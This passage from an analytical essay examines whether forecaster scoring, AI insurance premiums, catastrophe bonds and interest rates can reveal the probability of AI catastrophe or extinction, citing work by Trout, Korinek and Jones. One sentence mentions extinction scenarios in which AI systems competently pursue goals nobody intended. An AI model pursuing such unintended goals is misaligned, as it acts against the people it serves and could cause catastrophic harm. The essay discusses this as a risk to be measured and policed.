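Researchers can avoid waiting for the outcome by scoring forecasters against other people's forecasts. In one method, reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more if their group's median is close to another group's. They can collect the reward straight away, so a later extinction wouldn't affect it. In a trial with 1,284 people, participants trying to predict the answers of skilled forecasters were significantly more accurate than people who were paid nothing for accuracy.

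A forecaster who knows something the others don't may earn more by guessing what they will say than by revealing what she knows. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. He found the evidence for these methods generally weak, partly because participants often don't understand how the rewards work, and he does not yet recommend using them for policy.

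### What insurers can price

Insurance prices are more useful for estimating the risk of AI harm that people survive. An insurer that expects a customer's AI system to leak data or give ruinous financial advice can charge for the expected cost, and the customer will still be alive to file a claim. These prices could show which systems are failing more often and which safeguards reduce losses.

Insurers often don't charge for this risk separately, however. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) comes from ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that never mention AI, which the industry calls silent coverage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately,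 but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in persuading insurers to sell separate cover, but his co-authors include people from several established insurers.

As long as AI risk is part of a general policy, a steady premium is very weak evidence that AI is safe, because the insurer may not have calculated the risk. Trout and colleagues also report that insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and describe the new policies that explicitly cover AI as early and inconsistent. Exclusions make premiums even harder to interpret, because an insurer that becomes worried about AI and stops covering it should charge less for the remaining policy, even though it now thinks the risk is higher.

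A regulator who watches premiums should also check what the policies exclude, how much insurers will pay in total and how many customers can't get the cover they want. If the only insurer willing to cover a model developer limits the policy to $50 million, the regulator may learn more from that limit than from the premium.

Silent coverage can hide a risk for a long time, as it did with terrorism. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers had mispriced terrorism risk before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and rushed to exclude it afterwards. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. Trout and colleagues fear similar disruption after a large AI accident. They also point out that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three companies' models, so one fault could cause claims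 from thousands of customers at once.

To cover very large losses, insurers can sell catastrophe bonds. Investors pay in advance, and their money is held in a separate account. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back with extra interest. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), AI incidents that affect whole societies may lead to a market in such bonds. Trout and colleagues suggest using these bonds for the largest risks, together with government guarantees and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers.

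The extra interest would put a rough upper limit on the probability of the disaster. Suppose a one-year bond pays six percentage points more than a safe one, and investors lose everything if insured AI losses exceed $10 billion. If investors only want to break even on average, they think the chance of such losses is just under 6%. If they want three times their expected loss for taking the risk, they think it is about 2%.

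The regulator should not treat even this range as well informed. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI software, there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate how likely many customers are to suffer extreme losses at the same time, so insurers have to use figures from cloud outages and software failures instead. The price of an AI catastrophe bond would therefore depend partly on an assumption about how similar AI is to cloud computing.

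### From billions to extinction

Extrapolating from the prices of insurance against smaller AI losses to the chance of extinction is unreliable, because the result depends heavily on how fast the probability falls as losses grow. Suppose insurance prices imply a 10% chance each year of an AI loss above $1 billion. If the chance falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in the loss, the yearly chance of a loss above $100 trillion is 0.0001%. If it falls only about threefold, the chance is 0.03%, roughly 300 times as high. An analyst could hardly tell from prices for losses of up to $10 billion which rule holds at $100 trillion.

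A better curve would not solve the problem, because small claims and extinction would also have different causes. Most small claims involve AI systems that make mistakes, while the extinction scenarios that worry researchers often involve systems that competently pursue goals nobody intended. Better testing could make mistakes rarer and insurance cheaper without making systems with unintended goals less likely. It might even encourage companies to trust AI with more important decisions.

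Insurers also have no reason to distinguish between losses that would bankrupt them. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can lose at most $5 billion, whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion. A policy limit has the same effect, because the insurer pays the same amount for every loss above it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers will almost certainly exclude catastrophic AI risks if the law allows them to. Requiring them to cover these risks would produce a price, but only for losses up to the limit.

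The risk of extinction hardly affects the extra interest on a catastrophe bond, because extinction would make the investors' other bonds just as worthless. The extra interest reflects the chance of the specified disaster in futures where people survive.

### Yields in official work

Central banks already use bond yields to estimate expected inflation, so it would be a small step to use them for AI. Economists who advise central banks have mostly asked the reverse question, how AI would change the interest rate. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026, the economist Anton Korinek described two opposing effects on the natural rate. Investment in AI raises it, while workers who fear for their jobs lower it by saving more. He was presenting his own views, not the bank's.

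Korinek's two effects give a central bank the same reason for caution as the table of outcomes. If a surge of investment raises the rate by one percentage point and frightened workers lower it by one, the bank sees no change even though investment and workers' behavior are both changing quickly. Once AI can do all human work, he expects the natural rate to follow the growth rate of an economy run by machines, *A* − δ, where δ is the rate at which the machines wear out. With *A* at 40% a year and δ at 10%, the rate would be 30%. So he too expects very high rates eventually, but they may not appear early enough to serve as a warning.

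Christensen and Rudebusch also treat AI as one possible cause of the rise in the natural rate, rather than using the rate to measure AI risk. Their warning about changing premiums and uncertain models would apply even more strongly to an official who tried to infer a probability of extinction from a yield.

Officials can observe other signs directly. Korinek's early symptoms of a take-off include rapid advances in what AI systems can do and the flow of money, chips, energy and skilled people into AI. Trout and colleagues want regulators to have insurers work through specific AI disasters. The US government already asks insurers to model a terrorist attack each year, and Trout and colleagues suggest making AI part of one of those scenarios. The exercise would show who would lose money in a disaster and whether they could pay, but not how likely the disaster was.

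A government can decide how much to spend on preventing extinction without a market price for the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. But the 1% is a round number chosen for the calculation. According to Jones, many experts think the risk over the next decade or two is at least as large as the roughly 0.3% risk of death from COVID-19, so the government would still have to decide which figure to use.
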